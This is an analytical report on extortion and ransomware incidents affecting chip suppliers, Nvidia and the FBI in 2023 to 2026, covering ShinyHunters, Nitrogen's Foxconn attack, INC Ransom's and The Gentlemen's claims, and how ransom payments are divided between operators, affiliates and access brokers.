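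ShinyHunters' claims about how much it has stolen deserve less trust, because Sekoia found that they repeatedly exceeded what victims later confirmed. *Who is ShinyHunters?* (Folgner, 2026) gives two examples. The group claimed 284 million patient-related records from the medical distributor McKesson, which confirmed only that the data belonged to a subset of customers in two business units. The researcher Troy Hunt first counted 24.9 million email addresses in files stolen from the clothing company Carhartt, but only 12.9 million remained after he removed duplicates and test data.

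### The attack on the FBI

In May 2026, ShinyHunters attacked Instructure, the company behind Canvas, and the FBI published a warning about the group. On 21 September the group defaced the FBI's recruitment website and claimed to have data on almost all its agents and on job applicants. *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have 2-3TB of sensitive information about FBI employees* (Washenko, 2026) gives the claimed volume as two to three terabytes. The group gave the FBI a week to correct or withdraw the warning.

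*ShinyHunters Claims FBI Hack Via PeopleSoft Zero Day* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the group said it got in through a flaw in PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for managing staff and students, that had no patch. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later said the breach happened on a platform run by an outside supplier. Even the FBI therefore lost data from a system that another organisation managed, though here the attackers apparently exploited a software flaw instead of a token.

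Part of the claim proved true. The breach exposed the names, home addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers of nearly every FBI agent, according to *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement* (Greig, 2026). The FBI warned its employees that they and their families could be in danger. The attackers also accessed thousands of records about local police officers who work with the FBI.

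ShinyHunters does not seem to have asked for money. Kapko (2026), in *ShinyHunters claims attack on FBI exposes almost all agents*, quotes the group's complaint that the FBI wanted to damage victims' trust in it, "hoping nobody pays us". A group that sells promises to delete data has a commercial reason to care about its reputation, so the attack may have been meant to protect its income. But the group had also started a public dispute with the agency investigating it. After the first arrest became public, the group called the hack a marketing campaign and said it had never intended to publish the files, according to Arghire (2026), in *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*.

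In the same dispute, the group denied any connection with the Com, but Sekoia has high confidence that there is one. The Com's reputation for violence and harassment gives the group a reason to deny it, although the denial could be true of some of the people using the group's name.

### The September and October arrests

Police had already arrested people linked to ShinyHunters several times. The founders were mostly based in France, and Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums* records arrests there in June 2025. Others took over the name, and the thefts continued.

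On 15 September 2026, six days before the attack on the FBI, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man in Amsterdam. Krebs on Security and other outlets identified him as Pepijn van der Stap. A Dutch court had given him a four-year sentence in 2023 for offences including extortion and money laundering, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group*. Patel called him one of the group's alleged leaders. The Dutch police said only that they suspected him of playing a role in it, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). Greig writes that the suspect had left prison only in 2026. The FBI's totals go back to 2025, so they probably include attacks that others carried out while he was still in custody.

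The second suspect is Rey, a teenager from Amman who had been the public face of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Reuters reported that Jordan detained him on 28 September and that he was helping the FBI find other members. Jordan confirmed the arrest, according to The National's *Jordan says suspected ShinyHunters hacker arrested after FBI data theft claim* (2026).

Accounts differ on Rey's position in ShinyHunters. Krebs on Security reports that he took over the group after the Amsterdam arrest, following what Greig describes as a power struggle with van der Stap. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* (Marchive, 2026) describes him as the leader of a separate group trying to claim the ShinyHunters name. Both accounts may partly describe the same events, because nobody owns the name and the people who lost it could see a takeover as theft.

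### The ransom negotiators

Some extortion victims hire specialists to negotiate with the attackers. In October 2026, investigators began to suspect that two such negotiators had helped ShinyHunters.

The first was a Canadian executive, Edward Dubrovsky, whom the FBI arrested near Philadelphia on 8 October. The New York Post's *Ransomware negotiator arrested on federal charges as FBI probes hacking* (2026), citing Reuters, lists charges of conspiring to extort money by threatening to reveal confidential information and of interfering with commerce. A court in Texas had sealed the case, so the alleged conduct was not public. Krebs on Security's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026) cited unnamed sources linking the arrest to ShinyHunters. Patel announced the next day that agents had arrested a suspected co-conspirator of the group, whom he did not name.

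The other is an executive at a US negotiation firm. Krebs on Security reported on 19 October that, according to sources close to the investigation, the executive had helped the group run a website that pressured victims to pay. Waqas (2026), in *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims*, says the group used the site against nearly 100 organisations. This accusation is less well supported than the Canadian case because it rests on anonymous sources rather than a public charge.

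If either suspicion proves correct, the victims were in a worse position than they knew. A negotiator may learn how much a client's insurance covers, what the stolen files contain and how much the client is willing to pay. An extortionist with that information could set the ransom accordingly. Such access might also help explain how the group collected $70 million when so few victims elsewhere were paying, but nobody has shown that it does.

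### A new leak site and the imitators

ShinyHunters' old leak site went offline in the weeks after the arrests. It had listed 161 entries since October 2025, and 114 of the 157 named victims were in the United States. Several people then began using the group's name at the same time.

The security company Cyble assessed the claims in a report of 3 December 2026 and judged that the real ShinyHunters group runs a leak site that appeared on 23 November. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) sets out its reasoning. The main evidence is that the people behind the site signed messages with two PGP keys that the group had used in 2020. A PGP signature lets others check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. The people behind the site also named a forum account that the group had held since 2020.

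Cyble considers two other sets of accounts to be imitators. One, a Telegram channel called SHINYCORP 2, posed as Rey while reporting Rey's detention. It advertised 335.9 million records supposedly from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, along with data from Bank of America, AT&T and others. Most of its offers were data from old thefts, listed again without proof. The other, Espeon, gave the telecoms company Orange 48 hours to respond and asked $100,000 for data allegedly from Telegram. The two quarrelled in public but shared a Telegram handle and another contact address, which suggests that the same people ran both.

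The signatures are good evidence against these imitators, who could not produce them, but weaker evidence about who now runs the group. A member could have passed the old keys to someone else, and police can seize keys along with a suspect's computer. Cyble says investigators were operating Rey's accounts by 28 September, and the returning group treats the old leak site's key as compromised. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*, still described the return as unverified on 25 November, before Cyble published its analysis.

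Some of the callers seem to have started using another name. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reports that Okta linked a crew previously associated with ShinyHunters to a leak site called INCEPTION. The crew was still phoning companies' employees in November, after the arrests, but nobody had confirmed who ran the site.

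## Ransomware and data leaks at TSMC, Foxconn, Advantest and other chip suppliers

An attack on a chip supplier can stop a factory as well as steal data, and the supplier's customers may then run short of parts. The thieves who copied Snowflake and Salesforce databases took customer records, but most of their victims kept working.

It takes many companies to make an AI chip. Nvidia and other designers design the circuits but own no chip factories. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the chips on silicon discs called wafers. The foundry buys its machines from equipment makers such as Applied Materials, which buy vacuum gauges, power supplies and other components from firms such as MKS Instruments. Test machines made by the Japanese company Advantest check the chips, and assemblers such as Foxconn build them into servers. At every stage, IT contractors set up and maintain the computers.

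Many firms in this chain have only one or two approved suppliers for a component, because approving a new one can take months. A stoppage at a foundry reduces chip output, while a stoppage at an equipment maker only slows the foundry's expansion, because the machines already installed keep working. Inventory can cover a short interruption, and a supplier with spare capacity can catch up afterwards.

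Lost production shows up in a company's accounts within a quarter or two. The harm from stolen data is harder to measure, because it depends on what the files contain and who reads them.

### Halted production at MKS and Microchip

MKS found ransomware on its systems on 3 February 2023 and suspended work at some of its sites. Two of its three divisions had trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing customers' equipment. The company told investors it expected to lose at least $200 million in revenue that quarter. It did not say who had attacked it or whether it had paid a ransom.

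MKS's revenue for the quarter was $794 million, down from about $1.09 billion the quarter before. Chip makers were also cutting their equipment spending at the time, so the attack does not account for the whole fall. Revenue recovered to about $1 billion in the next quarter, which suggests that many customers had waited for their orders instead of cancelling them.

Within two weeks, on 16 February, Applied Materials forecast sales of about $6.4 billion for the quarter to April, after deducting $250 million for a cyberattack at a supplier. It did not name the supplier, but the timing and the products suggested it was MKS. Applied expected to lose more than MKS did, probably because one missing component can delay a machine that costs many times as much. It later reported sales of $6.63 billion, almost exactly what it would have forecast without the deduction. Either the parts arrived sooner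 than expected or other sales made up the difference.

Microchip Technology, an American maker of small control chips for cars, factories and military equipment, noticed suspicious activity on 17 August 2024. It shut down some systems, and some of its factories ran below normal levels. By 4 September it had restored its most important systems and had been shipping products again for more than a week. A ransomware group called Play claimed responsibility for the attack. Microchip confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' contact details and some scrambled passwords, but said it had found no evidence that they took customer or supplier data.

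Microchip reported $21.4 million in expenses from the attack. Its sales for the quarter, $1.16 billion, were still within the range it had forecast before the attack. The timing was lucky because Microchip and its customers were holding unusually large stocks of chips in 2024. The same interruption during the 2021 chip shortage would probably have stopped some customers' production lines.

### Stolen files at Nexperia and TSMC's contractors

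Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, in very large numbers. It confirmed in April 2024 that intruders had got into some of its servers in March. The operators of a leak site called Dunghill Leak claimed to have a terabyte of its data, including 371 gigabytes of design and product files, 246 gigabytes of engineering files, and files on customers such as Apple and SpaceX. They published samples that included employees' passports, confidentiality agreements and microscope images of components. Nexperia did not confirm that the samples were genuine.

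Researchers link Dunghill Leak to Dark Angels, a group that received a $75 million ransom from another company in early 2024, the largest known. There is no public evidence that Nexperia paid.

In June 2023, LockBit listed TSMC on its leak site, demanded $70 million and threatened to publish the company's passwords and network entry points. TSMC said nobody had broken into its own systems. The files came from Kinmax, a Taiwanese contractor that supplied and set up servers for TSMC. Kinmax said the attackers had got into a test environment and mainly taken installation instructions with default settings.

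TSMC stopped exchanging data with Kinmax and said the theft had not affected its operations or its customers' information. It also said it checks and reconfigures every piece of hardware before connecting it, so the default settings should have been of little use to an intruder. LockBit presumably named TSMC because a contractor could not have paid anything close to $70 million.

Data about TSMC leaked through another company again in November 2026. On 8 November a hacker offered 6.9 gigabytes of employee data on a criminal forum for three bitcoin, about $200,000. The files allegedly included contact, identification and banking details. *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider* (Greig, 2026) reports that TSMC notified US regulators four days later. TSMC said the information matched data held by an unnamed cloud provider and had nothing to do with its operations or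 customers. Investigators found no break-in at TSMC.

The hacker's asking price of three bitcoin was 1/350th of LockBit's demand. LockBit probably based its figure on what TSMC could afford, whereas the hacker's is closer to what a fraudster might pay for staff records. Nobody is known to have paid either amount.

### Advantest's delayed disclosure

Ransomware attackers got into Advantest's network in February 2026. The company matters to AI hardware because makers of advanced processors rely heavily on its testing machines. A long stoppage at Advantest would make it harder for these chipmakers to expand, though the machines they already own would keep working.

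In October, Advantest began telling individuals that the attackers had stolen personal information from its servers, according to *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The Japanese security writer 三村 (Mimura, 2026) lists Social Security numbers, passport numbers, and medical and financial information among the data that may be involved. The Social Security numbers suggest that some of those affected have worked in the United States.

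The people affected went eight months without a warning, which is a long time because criminals can use a stolen passport number immediately. But working out whose details are in a large set of stolen files can be slow. The disclosure concerned personal records, and there is no public evidence that the attackers took test programs or customers' chip designs. Those files would be more sensitive, because a test program describes in detail how a chip should behave.

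### Foxconn before 2026

Extortion groups have repeatedly attacked Foxconn, also called Hon Hai, which has more than 240 sites in 24 countries. In November 2020 a group called DoppelPaymer hit a plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, claimed to have encrypted about 1,200 servers and demanded roughly $34 million. The files it published were ordinary business documents.

LockBit claimed an attack on the Tijuana plant in May 2022. Taipei Times (2022) reported that Foxconn had to clear a production backlog there but expected no significant effect on the plant's overall operations. In January 2024, LockBit attacked Foxsemicon, a Foxconn affiliate that makes parts for chip-making equipment, and used the company's website to threaten to publish its data. None of these three attacks is known to have exposed customers' designs.

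### The attack on Foxconn's American factories

The May 2026 attack was more serious. On Friday 1 May, workers at Foxconn's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, lost their network connection. DysruptionHub, which reported the outage early, noted that state and company announcements had linked the campus to AI servers. Greig reports in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack impacting North American factories* that some employees went home and others worked with pen and paper.

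Foxconn at first played down the problem, describing "a technical issue" in a 7 May statement quoted in TMJ4's *Network outage halts production, impacting workers at Foxconn’s Mount Pleasant campus* (2026). On 11 May the ransomware group Nitrogen claimed responsibility for the attack. Foxconn confirmed the next day that a cyberattack had hit some of its North American factories and said they were returning to normal production. A worker told TMJ4 that week that the campus was still "running pretty slow" and that some staff had nothing to do.

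One anonymous employee's account may not describe the whole campus, but the company also acknowledged temporary disruption to some production lines, Focus Taiwan reported. The length of the disruption is less certain. AppleInsider (2026) gives about a week in one passage, but in another cites a report that manufacturing was affected until 12 May, which would be nearly twice as long.

Nitrogen claimed to have taken eight terabytes of data in more than 11 million files, including confidential drawings from Intel, Apple, Google, Dell and Nvidia. Foxconn did not say what data the attackers had reached or confirm that it had received a ransom demand. In CyberScoop's *Major tech manufacturer Foxconn confirms cyberattack hit North American factories*, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon said that Nitrogen's recent claims had lacked working file lists and included mostly older images.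 She thought the group might be exaggerating its thefts to get larger ransoms.

The sample files support at least part of the claim. AppleInsider at first found nothing from Apple in them. After receiving more files, it counted over 30 confidential Apple documents and judged them all genuine. The documents gave the dimensions of server racks, brackets and casings, and some of the drawings dated from March 2026. An older document described the processors, memory and board layout of Apple servers that used Intel chips.

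The sample also held files on several AI products. Some covered Nvidia's HGX boards, which carry eight AI processors each, in the Hopper and Blackwell generations and the H20 version for China. Others covered the processor trays for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 server racks. The sample also included a technical specification for the board that carries AMD's MI300X processors, and documents on Google servers and Intel's procedures for debugging hardware. This is good evidence that Nitrogen had real customer files, but not that it had eight terabytes of them.

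Coveware found a flaw in the tool Nitrogen usually uses against VMware ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. The tool corrupts the public key while encrypting files, so no private key can unlock them. If Nitrogen used it against Foxconn, the company would have had little reason to pay for a decryption key. The group could still have demanded money to keep the stolen files private.

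### WhiteArmor's demand

On 29 November 2026 a different group, WhiteArmor, listed Foxconn on its leak site. The group had emerged only in October, according to Jones (2026) in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*. WhiteArmor said it had 55 gigabytes of data and demanded $15 million in bitcoin.

WhiteArmor claims to have taken 30,120 files from Foxconn, according to ThreatRoundup's *Foxconn Confirms Breach as WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million* (2026). The files supposedly include recruitment and employee records with Chinese identity numbers and home addresses, supplier information, records of who entered factories, and bidding data. WhiteArmor threatened to publish them on 19 December. Monitum OT's *Foxconn confirms break-in to IT systems as extortion crew demands $15 million* (2026) says the claimed data covers job applicants and 1,546 employees, and found no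 suggestion that it includes customers' data.

Foxconn confirmed in early December that intruders had compromised some servers and that data from the group of companies had appeared on the dark web. It found no encryption, said operations were normal and expected no material effect on its finances. It did not explain how the intruders got in, but said it had patched "the relevant security vulnerabilities", so they probably exploited a software flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt*, describes the claimed theft as one of employee and supplier data.

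The demand looks high for this kind of material, at about $270,000 per gigabyte compared with about $29,000 for the TSMC staff records offered three weeks earlier. The bidding data might be worth more than the personal records, since a rival could use it to undercut Foxconn on a contract. But WhiteArmor may have asked for so much simply because Foxconn is a very large company.

### What the companies confirmed

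The table groups the main cases by the most serious harm the affected company has confirmed. The May attack on Foxconn would also belong in the second group if the company had confirmed that the leaked documents were genuine.

| Confirmed harm | Case | What the company confirmed | What others claimed or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production affected | MKS, February 2023 | Work suspended at some sites; shipments delayed | No public claim by a known group |
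| Production affected | Microchip, August 2024 | Factories slowed; staff contact details and scrambled passwords taken | Play claimed the attack |
| Production affected | Foxconn, May 2026 | Some North American production disrupted | Eight terabytes claimed; sample includes customers' server documents |
| Technical data taken | Kinmax and TSMC, June 2023 | Server installation files taken from Kinmax | LockBit claimed passwords and ways into TSMC's network |
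| Personal records only | Advantest, February 2026 | Personal information taken | None identified |
| Personal records only | TSMC, November 2026 | Staff data taken from a cloud provider | 6.9 gigabytes, allegedly with banking details |
| Break-in only | Nexperia, March 2024 | Intruders reached some servers | One terabyte claimed, including design and engineering files |
| Break-in only | Foxconn, November 2026 | Servers compromised; data on the dark web | 55 gigabytes of staff, supplier and bidding data |

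No company in the table has confirmed losing a chip design. Confirmed thefts more often involve personal records, partly because many countries require companies to tell people when their data is stolen. Few laws require companies to disclose the theft of technical drawings, so the confirmed cases probably understate how much technical data the groups have taken.

### Did any leak help a competitor?

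To copy an advanced chip, a competitor would need its complete layout, which specifies the shapes on every layer of the silicon. The competitor would also need a factory able to make the chip, and foundries keep the settings for each of the hundreds of manufacturing steps secret. An assembler such as Foxconn has little use for the layout or these settings, because it receives finished chips and needs to know how to mount, power, cool and test them.

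The Nitrogen sample fits this description. Most of it concerns boards, racks and casings, and AppleInsider thought the Apple files were of little use to anyone without an Apple server. Nvidia had already made some similar material public in 2024, when it contributed the designs of its GB200 rack and trays to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL* describes 3D models, drawings and long specifications that anyone can download.

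The leak could still do some harm because the sample also included manufacturing specifications for Nvidia's circuit boards, which may be more detailed than the published designs. A rival server maker could use them to save some engineering time, though it could also learn a lot by buying a server and taking it apart. AppleInsider suggested that rival AI companies might copy Apple's designs if Nitrogen had more detailed files on the servers that use Apple's own chips, but the sample contained no such files.

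The documents may be more useful to other attackers than to competitors. An analyst quoted by AppleInsider was mainly worried about files describing network layouts for Google and Intel projects, which could help someone look for weak points in data centres. Intel's debugging documents could likewise help someone look for flaws in its hardware, and an attacker wouldn't need a chip factory to use either set of files.

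Nexperia's files are more likely to contain chip technology that another company could use, if the group described them accurately. The group said they included production instructions as well as designs, and many companies have factories that can make diodes and transistors. But these are mature, low-priced products unrelated to the processors that train AI models.

No published leak in these cases is known to have given a competitor usable chip technology, though a company that benefited from stolen files would be unlikely to say so. Still, ransomware groups are poorly suited to stealing technology for competitors, because they take whatever they can reach quickly and then announce the theft, which warns the owner and exposes any buyer to lawsuits.

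A chip company worried about its competitors has more to fear from insiders and spies than from gangs that run leak sites, because insiders and spies can be more selective about what they steal. In 2025 TSMC fired two employees it suspected of stealing advanced trade secrets and trying to share them. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of the chip maker NXP, looking for designs.

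### Did any attack delay AI chips?

The May 2026 attack on Foxconn is the most likely case because it stopped work at a site linked to AI servers. On 14 May, two days after confirming the attack, Foxconn forecast that AI rack shipments would grow by a "high double-digit" percentage over the previous quarter (Malay Mail, 2026). Focus Taiwan reported that May revenue from Foxconn's cloud and networking division, which includes AI servers, was little changed from April.

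The full quarter was the best second quarter in Foxconn's history. Revenue was NT$2.53 trillion, up 41% on a year earlier (I-Connect007, 2026), while analysts had expected NT$2.37 trillion (Wu, 2026). The company expected its AI rack shipments to more than double over 2026 (I-Connect007, 2026). These figures rule out a large effect on Foxconn's total output.

Foxconn's quarterly results do not rule out a delay for particular customers. If the attack had cost Foxconn NT$25 billion in sales, the loss would have been only 1% of the quarter's revenue and much less than the amount by which revenue beat the forecasts. Some buyers may therefore have received their servers a week or two late without a noticeable effect on the accounts. Foxconn could also have moved some work to other factories. Any such delay would have affected the assembly of servers, not the manufacture of the chips inside them.

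The attack on MKS hit a company further up the supply chain, so any effect on AI chips would have taken longer to appear. It held up components for chip-making machines, and a late machine delays only the output that a foundry planned to add. In 2023 the main limits on Nvidia's supply were TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the supply of fast memory. MKS was shipping normally again within months. Nobody has traced a shortage of AI chips to that attack, to the one on Microchip, which does not make AI processors, or to the thefts of staff records.

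TSMC had to stop production in August 2018 after staff connected a new machine whose software carried a variant of the WannaCry ransomware. Nobody had targeted TSMC or demanded a ransom. The malware spread through several factories and took about three days to clear. TSMC expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue but to make up the delayed shipments in the next quarter. It later recorded a loss of about NT$2.6 billion ($85 million).

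In July 2020 X-Fab, a smaller foundry that makes specialised chips for cars, industry and medical devices, halted all six of its factories after a ransomware attack. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and customers could not quickly move those orders elsewhere. Losing three days of production at TSMC would matter far more in 2026 than it did in 2018, because buyers are waiting for almost every AI chip the company can make.

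## The 2026 ransomware claims against Nvidia and the trade behind them

Nvidia's suppliers hold many of its documents, so a thief can get them without entering Nvidia's network. In late 2026 two ransomware groups, The Gentlemen and INC Ransom, named Nvidia on their leak sites within 15 days of each other. Neither has shown that it broke into Nvidia itself. Both groups run ransomware-as-a-service. Someone leaked The Gentlemen's internal chats in May 2026, so outsiders know much about how that group makes money.

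### The Gentlemen's countdown

The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on 18 November with its logo, its stock ticker, a revenue figure of $303 billion and a countdown to 28 November. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the space for stolen data read "DATA INFO – SOON". The group gave an address on the encrypted messaging service Tox, apparently for negotiations, but published no sample and no price. Anyone could have copied the logo, ticker and revenue figure from a financial website.

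Nvidia said the next day that it was investigating an incident that might have affected a third-party partner, and that it had found no sign of any effect on its own systems or networks (Baros, 2026, *Nvidia dans le viseur du rançongiciel The Gentlemen*). It did not name the partner or say whether the partner held any of Nvidia's data. The statement slightly supports the claim, because it confirms that Nvidia was investigating an incident, but it does not connect that incident to The Gentlemen.

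The group's record is a reason to doubt its claim. Matthews quotes Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, who said The Gentlemen had exaggerated earlier claims, misidentified victims and reused old data. He expected either misattributed files or a small breach. The timing was also likely to draw attention, because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned six days earlier and the company had reported its quarterly results the day before. Glitchwire's *The Gentlemen List Nvidia on Extortion Site* (2026) notes that ransomware groups sometimes list companies they have not breached, hoping their reputation alone will bring a payment.

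The Gentlemen do not appear to have published any Nvidia files when the countdown ended. *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) still called the claim unconfirmed on 6 December, eight days after the deadline. A real leak from Nvidia would have been widely reported. The group may have had nothing worth showing, or it may have been negotiating with the unnamed partner.

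### INC Ransom's 650 gigabytes

INC Ransom's claim of 3 December came with more evidence. The group said it had about 650 gigabytes of files on projects from 2019 to 2026 and would publish them in 21 days. It posted 25 images of presentations, spreadsheets and diagrams, some marked as confidential Nvidia material. It also posted more than ten phone numbers that it said belonged to Nvidia executives and employees. It has not made its price public.

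*NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления* (Antipov, 2026) lists the files that INC claims to have. The engineering files include parts lists, computer-aided designs, test results, drivers, and firmware for the chips that start up and manage a server. The business files include contracts, requests for quotes, plans for new data centres, and details of joint projects with Oracle and Meta. INC also claims to have product roadmaps and prototype work, including some on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform for training large AI models.

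Rasa Jurgutytė, another Cybernews researcher, examined the images and found parts lists, manufacturing information and what were probably data-centre configurations. Much of this is material that a server manufacturer would need. She also found references to Ingrasys, a server maker owned by Foxconn. Nvidia gives confidential documents to the companies that build its hardware, so a document with Nvidia's confidentiality marking did not necessarily come from an Nvidia computer.

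A supplier is therefore the more likely source, although the roadmaps and the work for several large customers would be a lot for one supplier to hold. The references to Ingrasys do not prove that anyone broke into that company, nor do they link the files to the thefts from Foxconn in May and November, which other groups claimed. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) notes that INC's post leaves open whether the files came from Nvidia or a partner.

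INC has said its theft was unrelated to the earlier partner incident. According to InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026), the group also said that it had contacted some Nvidia employees and that most had shown no interest in talking. If that is true, the group may have published the phone numbers to pressure the company. The numbers would also help other criminals who phone employees and pose as the help desk.

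One reason to take INC more seriously than The Gentlemen is that the consultancy Accenture confirmed a limited compromise in the same week, after INC claimed to have stolen 35 gigabytes of its data. But 25 images don't prove that INC has 650 gigabytes. Lapsus$ claimed a terabyte from Nvidia in 2022 and released about 15% of it.

INC's countdown ends around 24 December. By 6 December, INC had not released the full set of files, and Nvidia had not responded to this claim specifically. Nvidia issued its 19 November statement two weeks before INC's post, so that statement cannot settle whether the claim is true.

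### The breach at a GeForce NOW partner

Nvidia did confirm a theft from a partner in May 2026. In some countries, other companies operate GeForce NOW, Nvidia's service for playing video games that run on remote servers. Attackers compromised the partner that served Armenia and exposed some users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and usernames, according to *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim* (Ferris, 2026). Nvidia said its own network and the services it runs itself were unaffected.

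Rankiteo's *NVIDIA* reports that someone using the ShinyHunters name had advertised GeForce NOW user records, with samples, on a criminal forum in the week of 2 May. The description largely matches what Nvidia confirmed, so this was probably the same data. The attribution to ShinyHunters is less certain, because several people have used that name. The advertised records also showed which users had turned on two-factor authentication, so a thief could pick out the accounts that a stolen password alone would open.

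In November Nvidia also disclosed unauthorised activity on Brev, its own cloud platform for developers, between 4 and 20 October. The intruder may have obtained SSH keys, credentials for logging in to remote computers, but Nvidia found no evidence of misuse. Glitchwire reports this incident but calls the Lapsus$ theft the last confirmed one to affect Nvidia's own systems directly. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Glitchwire counts only Nvidia's internal corporate network.

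### What a ransomware service provides

The Gentlemen appeared in mid-2025 as a closed group and began accepting affiliates later that year. LevelBlue, a security company, traces the group to a team of affiliates that had worked for Qilin, an older ransomware service, before starting their own. It says the group's manager is reportedly a Russian speaker who calls himself hastalamuerte.

They advertise on several criminal forums for penetration testers, whose legitimate job is to test a company's defences by attacking them. Affiliates get ransomware for most of the systems in a corporate network. Check Point Research's *DFIR Report* (2026) lists versions for Windows, Linux, BSD, network storage devices and ESXi virtual servers. A lone attacker would need a long time to write and maintain all of these. The service also runs the leak site and, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen*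 (2026), maintains several tools for switching off a victim's security software.

Affiliates can also get help with breaking in. The leaked chats revealed a database of roughly 14,000 FortiGate firewalls, devices that stand between a company's network and the internet. Glitchwire describes the devices as already compromised. Sophos' *Gold Sherwood* describes a list of devices with a known flaw, from which affiliates could choose victims, and a second list of remote-access logins found by guessing passwords. A known flaw means that attackers might be able to enter a device, not that they already have.

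The chats became public because someone broke into the group's servers. On 5 May 2026 a forum user called n345 offered the data for $10,000 in bitcoin, and three days later gave it away, according to Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis*. The files covered 22 chat rooms and about six months of conversations. The group rebuilt its servers and carried on. Montini and Abdelaziz's *The Gentlemen Ransomware* records that the group's leak site had named 1,103 victims by 16 November, 101 of them in the previous 30 days. According to a report by the security company Check Point, cited by Glitchwire, The Gentlemen accounted for 13% of the attacks that ransomware groups published in October, more than any other group.

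INC has run a similar service since July 2023 and has claimed more than 1,000 victims. Outsiders know less about how it works because nobody has published a comparable set of its chats.

### How the participants divide a ransom

BleepingComputer reported on 19 November that The Gentlemen offer affiliates up to 90% of each ransom, against the usual 70 to 80%. If a victim pays $1 million, the affiliate could therefore keep up to $900,000. The affiliate might have bought access to the victim's network from a broker for a fixed $3,000, a plausible price for a company of some size, and must pay the broker even if the victim doesn't pay the ransom.

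| Affiliate's share | Operator receives | Affiliate keeps, after paying the broker | Broker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $300,000 | $697,000 | $3,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $797,000 | $3,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $897,000 | $3,000 |

Raising the affiliate's share from 80% to 90% increases the affiliate's income by about an eighth but halves the operator's. The operator then needs twice as many ransoms to earn the same amount, so the offer makes sense only if it attracts many more affiliates or better ones. It may have done so, since Unit 42's *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks* describes the payouts as lucrative and counts them among the group's main strengths, along with its custom tools.

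The operator probably also carries out some attacks personally and does not have to share those ransoms with an affiliate. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* found eight different affiliate contact addresses in samples of the ransomware, and one belonged to the administrator. It also describes a victim who paid $190,000 after a demand for $250,000. If an affiliate took 90% of that payment, the operator would have received only $19,000.

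Affiliates can easily leave for a better offer. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* follows one affiliate across LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen. Competition for affiliates limits how much an operator can keep. Because affiliates move between groups, a company attacked by a group with a new name may be dealing with someone who has years of experience.

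### How access brokers set their prices

Brokers and affiliates get into networks in much the same ways. Check Point found that The Gentlemen's affiliates exploit unpatched devices, use logins from markets for infostealer data, or buy access from brokers.

A typical forum listing gives the company's country, industry and annual revenue, along with the type of access and its privileges. Sellers leave out the company's name because it could let a rival break in without paying or alert the company. Many sellers hold an auction, with a starting price and a higher price at which a buyer can end the bidding.

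Revenue affects the price of access because it limits what the victim can pay. Blackpoint Cyber found that The Gentlemen's operators look up a victim's finances in public business data before they set a demand. The buyer and seller are therefore both estimating how much the victim can pay. Higher privileges raise the price because they save the buyer work. Turning an ordinary employee's login into control of the network may take days, while a domain administrator's account gives that control at once.

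The security company Rapid7 studied offers of network access on three large forums in the second half of 2024 and found an average starting price of about $2,700. Nearly 40% of the offers cost between $500 and $1,000, and most included some level of privileges. Prices seem to have fallen since. Chainalysis, citing the research firm Darkweb IQ, put the average at $439 in early 2026, down from $1,427 three years earlier. The Rapid7 and Chainalysis figures cover different listings and are not directly comparable, but both are far below the size of a ransom. Chainalysis estimated that brokers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware victims paid.

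Sellers hide company names, so it is hard to tell how often access to technology firms is for sale. Leak sites give a rough indication. Technology firms make up 13% of The Gentlemen's known victims, or around 140 companies, behind manufacturers at 19%, according to Montini and Abdelaziz. The category is broad and counts a small firm that maintains other companies' computers the same as a chip designer.

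### How much victims pay

Chainalysis estimated that victims paid ransomware groups about $820 million in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024 and a peak of $1.25 billion in 2023. The apparent fall in 2025 may disappear when the estimate is revised, because analysts keep finding criminals' wallets after a year ends. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $814 million and later raised it by $78 million, which is more than the $72 million difference between 2024 and 2025.

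The fall in ransom payments since 2023 is more certain. It happened even though groups were claiming many more attacks, because a smaller share of victims paid. Among Coveware's clients who faced only data theft, the share who paid fell from 19% in the third quarter of 2025 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. The claims against Nvidia are also of data theft alone, since neither group has said it encrypted any of the company's systems.

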